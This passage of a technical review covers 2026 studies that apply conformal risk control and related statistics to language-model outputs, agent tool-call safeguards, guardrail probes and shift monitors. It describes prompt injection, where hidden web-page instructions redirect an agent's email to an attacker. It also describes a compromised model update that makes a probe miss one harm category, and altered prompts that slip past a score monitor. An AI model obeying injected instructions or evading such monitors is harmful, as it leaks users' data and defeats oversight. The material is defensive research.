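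Cherian and colleagues replaced the single threshold with one that varies with the prompt, using the method of Gibbs and colleagues that includes the new request in the fit. In one test, they divided the GPT-3.5-Turbo biographies mentioned earlier into five slices by page views. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because the confidence scores were so weak that a stricter limit would have left little text. With varying thresholds, the error rate was close to the target in every slice. Compared with a single threshold, the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure people.

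In their medical experiment, the filter had to remove every unsupported claim from 90% of answers. Meeting this guarantee with a standard confidence score left only 24% of the claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by using separate data to learn a combination of four confidence scores.

Another experiment fixed the amount of text to keep and let the guarantee vary. For each prompt, the system estimated how strong a guarantee it could give while keeping at least 70% of the claims, and reported that probability with the answer. An answer about the shingles vaccine lost almost all its text with a 90% guarantee but kept most of it with a 63% guarantee. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers had no unsupported claims. But even if the 63% figure is accurate, there is a 37% chance that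 the medical answer contains an unsupported claim. To judge which claims were supported, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared them with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with those references, as judged by an old model, rather than medical accuracy.

### Seventy-seven overlapping slices

The five page-view slices didn't overlap. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, ran a harder test on biographies of 8,541 people, using 77 overlapping slices defined by single attributes, such as sex, or by pairs of attributes. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, wrote the biographies.

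Liu and Wu first examined the confidence scores of individual claims. If a score is well calibrated, 70% of the claims that score 0.7 are true. One score was the share of additional biographies by the same model that repeated the claim. After standard recalibration of this score for Llama 2, the typical gap between the score and the share of true claims was 1.5 percentage points overall but 24 points in the worst slice. (These are square roots of the squared errors they report.) Including slice membership in the recalibration reduced the gap in the worst slice to 8 points and the overall gap to 1.2. The worst of 77 measured gaps is partly noise, but the same noise affected both methods, so it probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

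Liu and Wu then tested filters on whole biographies. Standard conformal filters met their overall targets almost exactly, but the average gap between a slice's coverage and the target was as large as ten points. They tried two methods that use slice membership. One added it to a quantile regression, as BatchGCP does, and the other repeatedly recalibrated the slice with the worst error. Both reduced the average gap for both models and all three confidence scores. The improvement was smaller than for individual claims, possibly because each biography counts as only one calibration example.

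Even perfect thresholds would have left a gap in these measurements because of chance. In a slice with 100 test biographies and a true coverage of 80%, the measured coverage would differ from 80% by about three points on average. The method of repeated recalibration also ran without its theoretical guarantee, because Liu and Wu found the stopping rule that supports the guarantee too conservative and instead stopped when the results on the calibration data no longer improved.

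### Choosing among sampled answers

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, March 2026) applies conditional thresholds to a different task. A language model generates several complete answers to a prompt, a second model, the verifier, rates them, and the system keeps those whose ratings meet a threshold. Coverage here is the probability that at least one of the kept answers is correct. The method, conditional factuality control (CFC), also builds on the work of Gibbs and colleagues. It adjusts the threshold to the prompt's estimated difficulty, so the system accepts lower-rated answers when the prompt is hard.

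The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, with five answers per problem and a 95% coverage target. Ye and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal slices by the verifier's average rating.

| Rule | Coverage overall | Coverage in the worst slice | Answers kept, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| Threshold fitted to difficulty, without the conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.0 |
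| CFC | 95.0% | 88.9% | 4.1 |
| CFC, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |

CFC was much better than a single threshold in the worst slice, but almost all of the gain came from using the difficulty estimate. The conformal correction, which provides the guarantee, made no clear difference on this dataset. Keeping the top-ranked answer to every problem gave the highest overall coverage and came within about two points of CFC in the worst slice.

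CFC's guarantee also doesn't cover these five slices, because it covers only weightings that are quadratic functions of the difficulty estimate, and no such function equals 1 in one slice and 0 in the others. The shortened sets have no guarantee, because the system drops some answers after applying the threshold. On TriviaQA, where the target was 75% and the fit included the two slices, coverage in the worse slice was 74.1% for the full sets, 65.2% for the shortened ones, and 56.7% with a single threshold.

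The coverage theorem also has a gap. It is stated for any target the developer chooses, but its proof doesn't account for prompts where the model never generates a correct answer, and a system can't keep an answer that was never generated. In a test on Flickr8k image captions, keeping both available captions for every image gave 97.8% coverage, so no threshold could have reached a 99% target. The same limit may explain why no method reached 95% coverage in the hardest GSM8K slice.

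Ye and colleagues add a version with a high-probability guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the average over all prompts. In their simulations they set its failure probability δ to 0.90. By the theorem's definition, the guarantee holds with only 10% probability, so they may have meant 90% confidence.

### A tree of slices

A developer may want guarantees at several levels of detail, such as all questions, each subject and each difficulty level within a subject. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges such subsets in a tree. Its method, HG-CRC, decides whether a model should answer a question or abstain. It is designed to keep the error rate among answered questions within a target α at every node of the tree, with probability at least 1−δ.

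The model has an uncertainty score for each question and answers only if the score is at or below a threshold, so a larger threshold means more answers. In the experiments, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. Calibration and use follow five steps:

1. Divide δ equally among the nodes of the tree, as in the Bonferroni correction.
2. Start with the deepest nodes. At each one, try 100 thresholds and compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate among the questions the model would answer.
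3. Choose the largest threshold whose bound is within the target. If no threshold passes, leave the node uncertified.
4. Remove the calibration questions that the node's threshold accepts, and calibrate the parent on the rest.
5. For a new question, try the deepest node first and move up the tree until a certified node's threshold accepts the question. If none does, abstain.

Step 4 is necessary because the deeper nodes tend to answer the easier questions. If the developer calibrated the parent on all the questions in its slice, the parent would seem safer than it is on the harder questions that reach it.

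HG-CRC's bounds are meant to hold with high probability for the calibration set in hand. Despite its name, it doesn't use the conformal risk control of Angelopoulos and colleagues, which bounds the expected loss and needs less data. With a 10% error target, a δ of 5% and five nodes, each node gets a δ of 1% and needs at least 44 answered calibration questions to be certified, even if none of the answers is wrong. Salem and colleagues admit nodes with as few as 30 questions, so some nodes could use up part of δ with no chance of certification.

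### What the guarantee covers at each node

The theorem limits the error rate among the questions each node answers. This differs from the error rate in the node's slice, because a parent may answer some of the slice's questions.

Suppose the tree has a node for hard questions, which answers 100 of them and gets ten wrong. The root answers another 100 questions that the deeper nodes rejected. Ninety of these are easy, with two errors, and ten are hard, with eight errors. Both nodes have an error rate of 10%, but across the two, the model has answered 110 hard questions and got 18 wrong, an error rate of 16.4%.

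The problem is worse when a slice has too few examples to certify. Falling back to a parent lets the model still answer some of the slice's questions, which Salem and colleagues present as an advantage, but the parent's guarantee is an average over everything it answers. In a different tree, where the node for hard questions is uncertified, the root might answer 90 easy questions with two errors and ten hard ones with eight. Its error rate would be 10% overall but 80% on the hard questions it answers. A developer who needs a guarantee in each slice can instead make the model abstain whenever the slice's own threshold rejects a question.

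### Results on ARC Challenge

Salem and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from ARC Challenge, a public benchmark. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty score. The tree had five nodes, one of which was redundant because all the questions belonged to a single subject. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions into equal halves for calibration and testing. They set the error target at 10% and δ at 5%.

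| Model | Participation, single threshold | Participation, HG-CRC | Error rate, single threshold | Error rate, HG-CRC | Trials over target, single threshold | Trials over target, HG-CRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

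For Qwen and Llama, HG-CRC never exceeded the target in 500 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The 0.6% limit applies to random splits of these 1,172 questions and doesn't account for how a new set of questions might differ. HG-CRC lowered participation by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. About 11 of Qwen's 37 points came from the Bonferroni correction. Without it, Qwen would have answered 58.4% of the questions, still with no trial over the target.

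The last two columns count trials in which the error rate over all answered questions was too high. Salem and colleagues also report that the worst group's error never exceeded the target for these two models, but this figure doesn't seem to separate the difficulty slices. When Qwen answered every question, its overall error rate was 12.6%, and the reported excess in the worst group was 2.6 points, exactly the amount by which the overall rate exceeded the target. A later comparison does separate the slices, and in the worst one, the error rate with HG-CRC exceeded the target in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 2.2% for Llama.

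### Choosing the largest threshold that passes

The single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at any sample size.

Part of the excess probably arises because violations were counted by comparing the target with the error rate observed on the test half, which is itself subject to chance. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 500 questions in each half, and the model gets 89 of these 1,000 wrong. The true error rate in the pool is 8.9%, within the target. But in about 9% of splits, the calibration half contains at most 38 errors, so the threshold passes, and the test half contains at least 51, which counts as a violation.

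Choosing among 100 thresholds may also contribute, and this is a gap in the proof. A Clopper-Pearson bound with a δ of 5% limits the chance of error to 5% only for a single threshold chosen in advance. Suppose the uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness, and the model's error rate is just above 10% at every threshold. A threshold that accepts 50 calibration questions passes if the model gets at most one wrong, which has a probability of 3.4%. One that accepts 500 passes if the model gets at most 38 wrong, which has a probability of 4.0%. The probability that at least one of the two passes is 6.9%, and more thresholds would raise it.

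The error rate among answered questions can rise or fall as the threshold increases, because both the errors and the number of answers change. It therefore isn't monotone, although Salem and colleagues refer to a "monotone" rule in their proof. As a result, a larger threshold can pass by luck after several smaller ones have failed. The harmful-request filter in earlier sections avoids this problem because a stricter threshold catches every request that a looser one catches, so if a loose threshold passes, all the stricter ones pass too.

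One remedy is to extend the Bonferroni correction to all the thresholds. With five nodes and 100 thresholds at each, every test gets a δ of 0.01%, so a node needs at least 88 correct answers to pass, even with no errors. The difficulty nodes had only about 110 to 120 calibration questions each, so few thresholds would pass. Another remedy, which avoids dividing δ among the thresholds, is to test them in a fixed order, from small to large, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can then choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The order should start at a threshold that accepts enough questions to have a chance of passing.

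### Reusing the calibration data

The version of HG-CRC in the experiments also uses the same calibration questions at every level of the tree. The deeper nodes' thresholds determine which questions remain for the parent, so the remaining questions are no longer an independent sample of those the parent will receive in use.

Salem and colleagues allow for this by adding a slack term to δ for each node. The slack is the probability that adding one question to the calibration data would change the decision to answer a new question. They estimated it by leaving out one calibration question at a time. The average estimate was below 0.5%, which would raise the total failure probability across five nodes from 5% to at most 7.5%. But the largest estimate on ARC was about 34%, and with that slack the bound on the failure probability exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Salem and colleagues acknowledge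 that the worst-case guarantee is much weaker than the main results suggest.

The argument for the slack term also overlooks that changing a few decisions changes a node's error rate only slightly but can greatly change the probability of exceeding the target. If many calibration sets lead to error rates just under the 10% target, a tiny increase could push all of them over. The proof also compares HG-CRC with an idealised procedure that recomputes the thresholds for every new question. The proof for that procedure relies on exchangeability alone, which supports guarantees on average but not Clopper-Pearson bounds.

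A second version avoids the reuse by calibrating each level on separate data. On ARC, it reduced participation by 0.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model, and violations did not clearly differ between the two versions over 200 trials. Its basis is sound apart from the choice among 100 thresholds, and it loses little participation, so a developer who wants a proof has little reason to prefer the other version.

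### When hard questions become more common

Salem and colleagues also tested a mixture shift. The three difficulty slices were equally common in the calibration data, but half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy. The table shows how often the overall error rate exceeded 10%. They had defined difficulty by the same score that the thresholds use, so they repeated the test with difficulty defined by another model's score.

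| Model | Single threshold, own difficulty score | Separate thresholds, own difficulty score | Single threshold, other model's score | Separate thresholds, other model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The 47% is the most prominent number in the paper's abstract, but the fix in this test was an ordinary separate threshold for each slice, without the tree or the Bonferroni correction.

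Another comparison tested HG-CRC under the shift against a single threshold that accepted the same share of questions. In the worst difficulty slice, both methods exceeded the target in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 1.4% for Llama. For Gemma, HG-CRC exceeded it in 5.4% of trials and the single threshold in 8.6%. When a single threshold accepted its usual, larger share of questions, it exceeded the target in the worst slice in 70% to 96% of trials across the models, with and without the shift. Salem and colleagues conclude that HG-CRC's apparent advantage comes mostly from answering fewer questions.

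The paper argues that the tree still has a benefit because it finds a safe level of participation automatically, whereas the matched single threshold took that level from HG-CRC. A developer could also make a single threshold more cautious by lowering its error target, but the paper didn't test this simpler alternative.

Changing the prompt can be as harmful as changing the mixture. When Qwen was prompted to reason step by step but the threshold had been calibrated on the standard prompt, 20.3% of its answers were wrong. Recalibrating on the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but participation fell from 67% to 36%. For Llama and Gemma, the same change of prompt lowered the error rate, so a developer can't assume that keeping an old threshold will shift the error rate in a particular direction.

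### MMLU-Pro

The results were much weaker on MMLU-Pro, a harder collection of questions with ten options each. Qwen and Gemma would have got more than 56% of the questions wrong if they had answered all of them. They had to abstain on at least 51% to meet a 10% error target, according to Kotte's formula. They actually abstained on nearly all of them, because their uncertainty scores didn't identify a large enough set of reliable answers.

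Llama answered 9.1% of the questions with a single threshold and 2.7% with HG-CRC. The reported error rate in the worst group was still 1.4 points above the target with HG-CRC. The benefit of the Bonferroni correction was clearer on MMLU-Pro than on ARC because the MMLU-Pro tree had many more nodes. In one test, removing the correction raised the share of trials over the target from 0.6% to 14.0%. However, the model answered fewer than 2% of the questions in that test, so a few errors could determine whether a trial exceeded the target.

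### From correct answers to safe ones

In some uses, a wrong answer can directly cause harm, as when a model tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine. The error rate on medical questions is then direct evidence about safety. But the medical filter treated all unsupported claims alike, whether they gave a wrong dose or a wrong approval date. A developer concerned with patient safety would need a loss that distinguishes the two.

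In other settings, accuracy and safety can conflict. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are more dangerous than inaccurate ones, and a filter for false claims would not remove the accurate ones. Confidence scores help separate questions a model can answer from those it can't, but they can be just as high for a harmful recipe as for a harmless one.

Cherian and colleagues tested their method only on factual claims, but they mention that the loss could also measure toxic or discriminatory content. Their theorem requires that deleting claims never increases the loss. This holds when the loss counts false claims, but it can fail when the loss measures harm. If an answer recommends a drug and warns against taking it with alcohol, deleting the warning makes the answer more dangerous. The theorem also assumes that an empty answer has zero loss, but refusing to answer someone who asks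 about an overdose can also be harmful.

Labels are also harder to obtain, because people or models have to judge whether a response is harmful, whereas multiple-choice questions have an answer key. Salem and colleagues found that flipping 5% of the calibration labels at random reduced Qwen's participation from 85% to 57% and lowered its error rate. Most of the flips turned right answers into apparent errors, which made the threshold stricter. A judge that consistently overlooks one kind of harm would have the opposite effect in the slice where that harm occurs.

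Safety targets can be far stricter than the 5% to 25% error rates in these experiments. As calculated earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a slice meets a 0.1% target takes 2,995 tests without a failure. That is more than twice the 1,172 questions that Salem and colleagues took from ARC Challenge.

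## Experiments on safety filters and agents' tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. Different arguments of the same call carry very different risks. Suppose an agent reads a web page before writing an email. The user may well want text from the page in the body of the email. But if instructions hidden in the page change the recipient, the agent may send private information to an attacker. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

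*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) groups tool-call arguments into slices by role. The roles include destinations (such as recipients and payment accounts), credentials, commands and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's intent and the safeguard lets the argument through. A role's violation rate is its number of violations divided by its total number of arguments, including harmless and blocked ones. The developer sets a target for each role.

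### The price of seeing only the total

Destinations made up about 12% of the arguments in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the text agents read during banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. By the formula for hidden slices, the violation rate among destinations can therefore be as high as about 8% when the overall rate is 1%. A developer can keep the rate among destinations to 1% by lowering the overall target to 0.12%. Rahman and colleagues prove that a safeguard that is given only the total loss has no better option, and they call this the "price of coarseness".

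The proof compares two worlds in which every call has ten arguments, one of them a credential, and an attacker has altered one argument in 5% of calls. The altered argument is always part of the content in the first world and always the credential in the second. The safeguard behaves identically in both because the detector's scores have the same distribution and each altered call that gets through adds the same amount to the total loss.

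If it lets through a share q of the altered calls, the overall violation rate is 0.05q/10, or 0.5% × q. In the second world, all of these violations affect credentials, so the credential rate is 5% × q. To keep that rate at or below 1%, q must be at most 20%. The overall rate is then at most 0.1%, which is the credential target multiplied by the credentials' share of arguments.

In the proof, the scores don't distinguish altered calls from clean ones, so the safeguard can stop 80% of altered calls only by stopping 80% of all calls. It has to do this in the first world too, where nobody ever alters a credential. A safeguard calibrated by role would let credentials through in that world, because the calibration set would contain no altered credentials. In the second world it would have to block 80% of credentials, but it could leave the other nine arguments alone.

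A real detector's scores carry some information, so the problem is usually smaller than in this example. A developer can also avoid it by recording which argument each attack altered.

### One threshold per role

The detector gives each argument a score that rises with its resemblance to the untrusted text and falls with its resemblance to the user's request. The safeguard lets an argument through if its score is at or below the threshold for the argument's role. The developer calibrates each role's threshold separately by conformal risk control, counting violations instead of missed requests. When an argument's score is above the threshold, the safeguard restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise abstains or refers the call to a person.

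Rahman and colleagues also give a high-probability version. It divides δ among the roles and requires the Clopper-Pearson bound on each role's violation rate to be within that role's target. Choosing the best of many thresholds weakened the guarantee for HG-CRC, but it doesn't weaken this one, because a role's violation rate counts all its arguments and can only rise as the threshold loosens. The chosen threshold can therefore be unsafe only if the Clopper-Pearson bound is too low at the fixed point where the true rate first exceeds the target. That happens with probability at most δ.

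### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

The AgentDojo experiments used recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The safeguard acted on the recordings, so the agents couldn't try again after it blocked a call. Utility is therefore an estimate of how many tasks would still have succeeded.

With a 1% target for destinations, the average violation rate ranged from 0.0% to 0.3% across models, and utility ranged from 9.4% to 14.9%. Rahman and colleagues compared these results with those of four single-threshold rules, some of which give extra weight to high-risk or rare roles. Each rule exceeded the 1% target on at least one model, and the highest violation rate was 21.2%. One rule reduced utility to 0.4% on one model.

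Part of the lost utility comes from small calibration sets, which ranged from 145 to 531 destination arguments depending on the model. With 531, the safeguard is allowed to let through up to four violations, but with 145 it is not allowed any, so its threshold must lie below the lowest score of any altered destination.

These results also used an unrealistic detector, which reads the attacker's text that defines the violations. Rahman and colleagues use it only as an upper limit on detector quality. With a detector that a developer could deploy and a 2% target, the average violation rate was at most 0.2% for every model. The table shows averages over the six models with the deployable detector.

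| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if the safeguard blocks calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious calls entirely | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| One fixed threshold for all arguments | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, one threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
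| Conformal, one threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate thresholds for each role stopped every attack. The fixed threshold stopped nearly as many, and the agent completed almost three times as many tasks with it when the safeguard could only block. Restoring trusted values closed much of the gap in completed tasks. The two conformal methods are hard to compare fairly because the single threshold had an overall target of 10%, while the separate thresholds had targets of 1% or 2%.

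Dilution was more extreme on InjecAgent, a second prompt-injection benchmark. With GPT-4o mini and an overall target of 10%, a single conformal threshold let through every attacked destination. The overall violation rate was still only 2.9%, apparently because attacked destinations were so rare. Calibrating by role reduced the violation rate for destinations to zero.

The guarantee covers only the values of arguments, but an agent can also cause harm by choosing the wrong tool, leaving out an action or making calls in the wrong order. The safeguard also needs the correct role for each argument. When Rahman and colleagues assigned wrong roles to 10% of arguments, the violation rate for destinations was 1.9%. When they assigned wrong roles to 30%, it was 4.5%.

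### Too few credentials to certify

Credentials were much rarer than destinations. The calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credentials, depending on the model and the random split. Even 22 can't support a target below 1/23, or 4.3%, so a 1% target for credentials alone was impossible.

Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with destinations and commands. The pooled role had enough examples for a 1% target with every model, and they observed no credential violations. But the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. For GPT-4o, the pool contained about 500 calibration arguments, of which 8 to 22 were credentials. If the proportions are the same in use and every violation involves a credential, a 1% violation rate in the pool would mean a rate among credentials of 23% (if 22 were credentials) to 63% (if 8 were).

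Combining the credentials examples from all six models would give about 91. With no violations, that supports a bound of about 3% on the violation rate at 95% confidence, but only if the six models are treated as interchangeable. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe credentials as controlled in the experiments but not individually certified.

### Several arguments from one episode

The calibration counts individual arguments, but an agent may produce several in the same role during one task. If it sends an email to five colleagues, the five recipients are not independent evidence. If 500 destination arguments come from 100 tasks with five each, the smallest possible target is 1/501 (about 0.2%) when counting arguments, but 1/101 (about 1%) when counting tasks.

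Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their main results assume independent arguments, and that correlation between arguments can make their high-probability bounds too low. In their data, each episode contained at most one attacked argument per role, so correlation affected the count of harmless arguments but didn't cause repeated violations.

They suggest two alternatives for other settings. The developer can keep one randomly chosen argument per role from each episode, or count an episode as a failure if at least one argument in the role is a violation. The second option also changes the guarantee to a limit on the share of episodes with a violation. This is stricter than limiting violations to the same percentage of arguments, because a long episode has more chances to fail.

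### When attacks are rare

A role's violation rate depends on how often attackers target it:

violation rate = share of arguments attacked × share of attacks that succeed.

In the AgentDojo data, attackers targeted between 85% and 94% of destination arguments, so the violation rate was close to the attack success rate. Real traffic probably contains far fewer attacks. If attackers target one destination in 200, a safeguard that lets every attack succeed has a violation rate of at most 0.5%, which meets a 1% target.

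A threshold calibrated on attack-heavy data stays conservative when attacks become rarer, provided the attacks themselves don't change. Recalibrating on ordinary traffic is dangerous because the formula then permits a much looser threshold. Rahman and colleagues recommend calibrating only on attacked arguments, which gives a guarantee on the attack success rate that holds however common attacks are. A 1% target requires at least 99 attacked arguments in each role.

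### Results under shift without a guarantee

Rahman and colleagues also tested thresholds on models and attacks not in the calibration data. The role-specific thresholds met a 2% target for destinations in all eight conditions, with no violations. A fixed threshold modelled on an earlier defence met it 61% of the time on average.

These results are observations, not guarantees, because the calibration and test arguments were no longer exchangeable. Without recalibration, the only bound that applies is the target plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance is 0.2, a 2% target becomes a 22% bound. The developer usually doesn't know the distance.

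Fixed thresholds for each role, without the conformal correction, also met the target in all eight conditions, so the correction wasn't responsible for the good results either. When Rahman and colleagues set new thresholds on data from the new conditions, the conformal thresholds met the target 97.5% of the time and the fixed ones 89.4%. The old thresholds had done better than either, which suggests that they were stricter than necessary.

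A harder test used attacks in which the harmful value didn't appear word for word in the text the detector read. One version of the detector ranked altered destinations worse than chance in this test. With a fixed threshold carried over from the original attacks, the violation rate averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating by role reduced the average to 0.04%, but the safeguard then blocked or changed 84% of harmless arguments.

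### Holding out a whole family of hazards

A random split of the test data puts examples of every known slice into both halves, so it can't show how a system handles a slice absent from calibration. Rahman and colleagues tested unseen slices by calibrating on three of AgentDojo's four tool groups and testing on the fourth, which gave 24 combinations across six models. The role-specific conformal thresholds met a 2% target in all 24, with a worst violation rate of 1.5%, while a single conformal threshold met it in 12. The safeguard blocked or changed 42% of harmless arguments.

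*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) used the same design to study the screening of DNA-synthesis orders for toxins. Language models supplied one of the screener's three scores, but the study did not test a language model itself. The toxins came from animals in different biological families. Hasan held out one of ten families at a time, trained and calibrated the screener on the remaining data, and tested it on toxins from the held-out family.

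The main difficulty is excluding the held-out family from every stage. Two of the scores measured how closely an order resembled known toxins, so Hasan recomputed them each time without the held-out family. But the language models' prompt named some toxins as examples, and Hasan acknowledges that these could belong to the held-out family. To apply the design to malware, the developer of a harmful-request filter would have to remove malware from the calibration set, the classifier's training data, and any examples in its prompt.

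Hasan observed no misses in any family, but each family contained only 5 to 29 toxins. With no misses, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is 45% for five tests and 10% for 29. By the rule for unseen slices explained earlier, even perfect results in ten families also can't support a target below 1/11, or 9%, for a new family. That rule assumes that the new family is typical, which may not be true of a novel hazard.

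### Thresholds after a model update

The detector in the tool-call experiments compared pieces of text, so a developer could apply it to another model. Other safety filters, such as guardrail probes, depend on the internal workings of one model. A guardrail probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied what happens when a developer replaces the model but keeps the probe and its threshold.

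They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then measured the false-positive rate on the new one. The tests covered 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two updates were tested on two datasets, which made 18 comparisons in total. In the first phase, mostly updates from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, which covered later releases and training steps, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

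The largest increase in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, after an update of Mistral-7B. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell by 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more prompts cross the threshold. With normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases a false-positive rate of 1% to 15%.

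In another Mistral update, the scores moved the other way. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.004. An evaluator who checked only AUROC would have missed both problems. Across the first phase and many layers of the models, a check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A check that estimated the rate from stored harmless prompts flagged 92% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

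The repair needs no new labels. In the first phase, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target value. Their threshold allows ten false positives among the 1,000 prompts. The conformal formula would allow nine, and would guarantee that the false-positive rate is on average no higher than the target if the stored prompts are exchangeable with later harmless ones. The developer also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because when 1% of them were harmful, the reset threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

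Resetting the threshold controls only false positives, so it doesn't restore the old detection rate. An overall check can also miss a problem in one subset. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. In one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either check. A check using labelled harmful prompts from each category detected all three successful attacks, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing those attacks and haven't tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

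### Monitoring a classifier's scores

Testing with stored prompts can detect a change in the model but not in what users ask. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor for changes in incoming prompts. The monitor measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores and an earlier set, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using streams of prompts that contain no shift.

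The experiment combined four safety classifiers with five kinds of shift, such as paraphrased prompts and mixed languages. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong counted a run as successful if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. All the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, successful alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

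Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful while the earlier ones were harmless. The monitor therefore detected a change in the proportion of harmful prompts as well as in wording. Even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would set off the alarm, since its scores should rise when harmful prompts arrive. The 86.8% is the rate at which the monitor detected changes in the score distribution, and the experiment didn't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. One kind of shift hid harmful requests in long texts, but the software cut off the texts so early that only harmless material remained in two thirds of them.

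The monitor can also miss the failures that matter most. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an attack had altered to fool one classifier, and that classifier's monitor failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs. The prompts received low scores, so they looked like ordinary harmless traffic.

A shift in a small slice is also hard to detect because it affects so little of the traffic. In a simulation with a window of 100 scores, shifted prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of streams. A change confined to Welsh requests would probably go unnoticed if they made up 5% of traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected shifts affecting 4% of traffic, but it took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was 7% in one run and nearly 100% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

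A harmless change in the mix of traffic can also set off the alarm. For one classifier, the original monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the traffic included creative writing, code and long conversations. Setting the alarm threshold on similar traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

After an alarm, Leong tried to restore coverage with density-ratio weighting. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every calibration example received the same minimum weight and the method changed almost nothing. The equal weights put the effective sample size at its maximum of 300, which a developer could easily mistake for a good sign.

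Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers helped on one kind of shift, a set of real jailbreak prompts. Coverage with Llama Guard rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. But all the calibration examples were labeled "harmless" and all the later ones "harmful", so the test combined a change in labels with a change in wording. Leong therefore presents the coverage figures as measurements of a heuristic and claims no guarantee.

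## Bounding failure rates in a safety test suite

A Clopper-Pearson bound on a slice's failure rate is valid only if the test prompts are independent random draws from the slice and the evaluator counts every failure correctly. Safety test suites often break both conditions.

### What the prompts are a sample of

To draw prompts at random, an evaluator needs a sampling frame, a list or procedure that can produce every prompt the claim is about. A log of last month's requests is a frame for last month's traffic. A program that combines each of 50 harmful goals with each of 40 disguises is a frame for those 2,000 combinations. If experts write 100 prompts by hand, the only frame is the list itself, so the results support claims about only those 100 prompts.

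The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes these two kinds of claim in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of publication AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy because they also accounted for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

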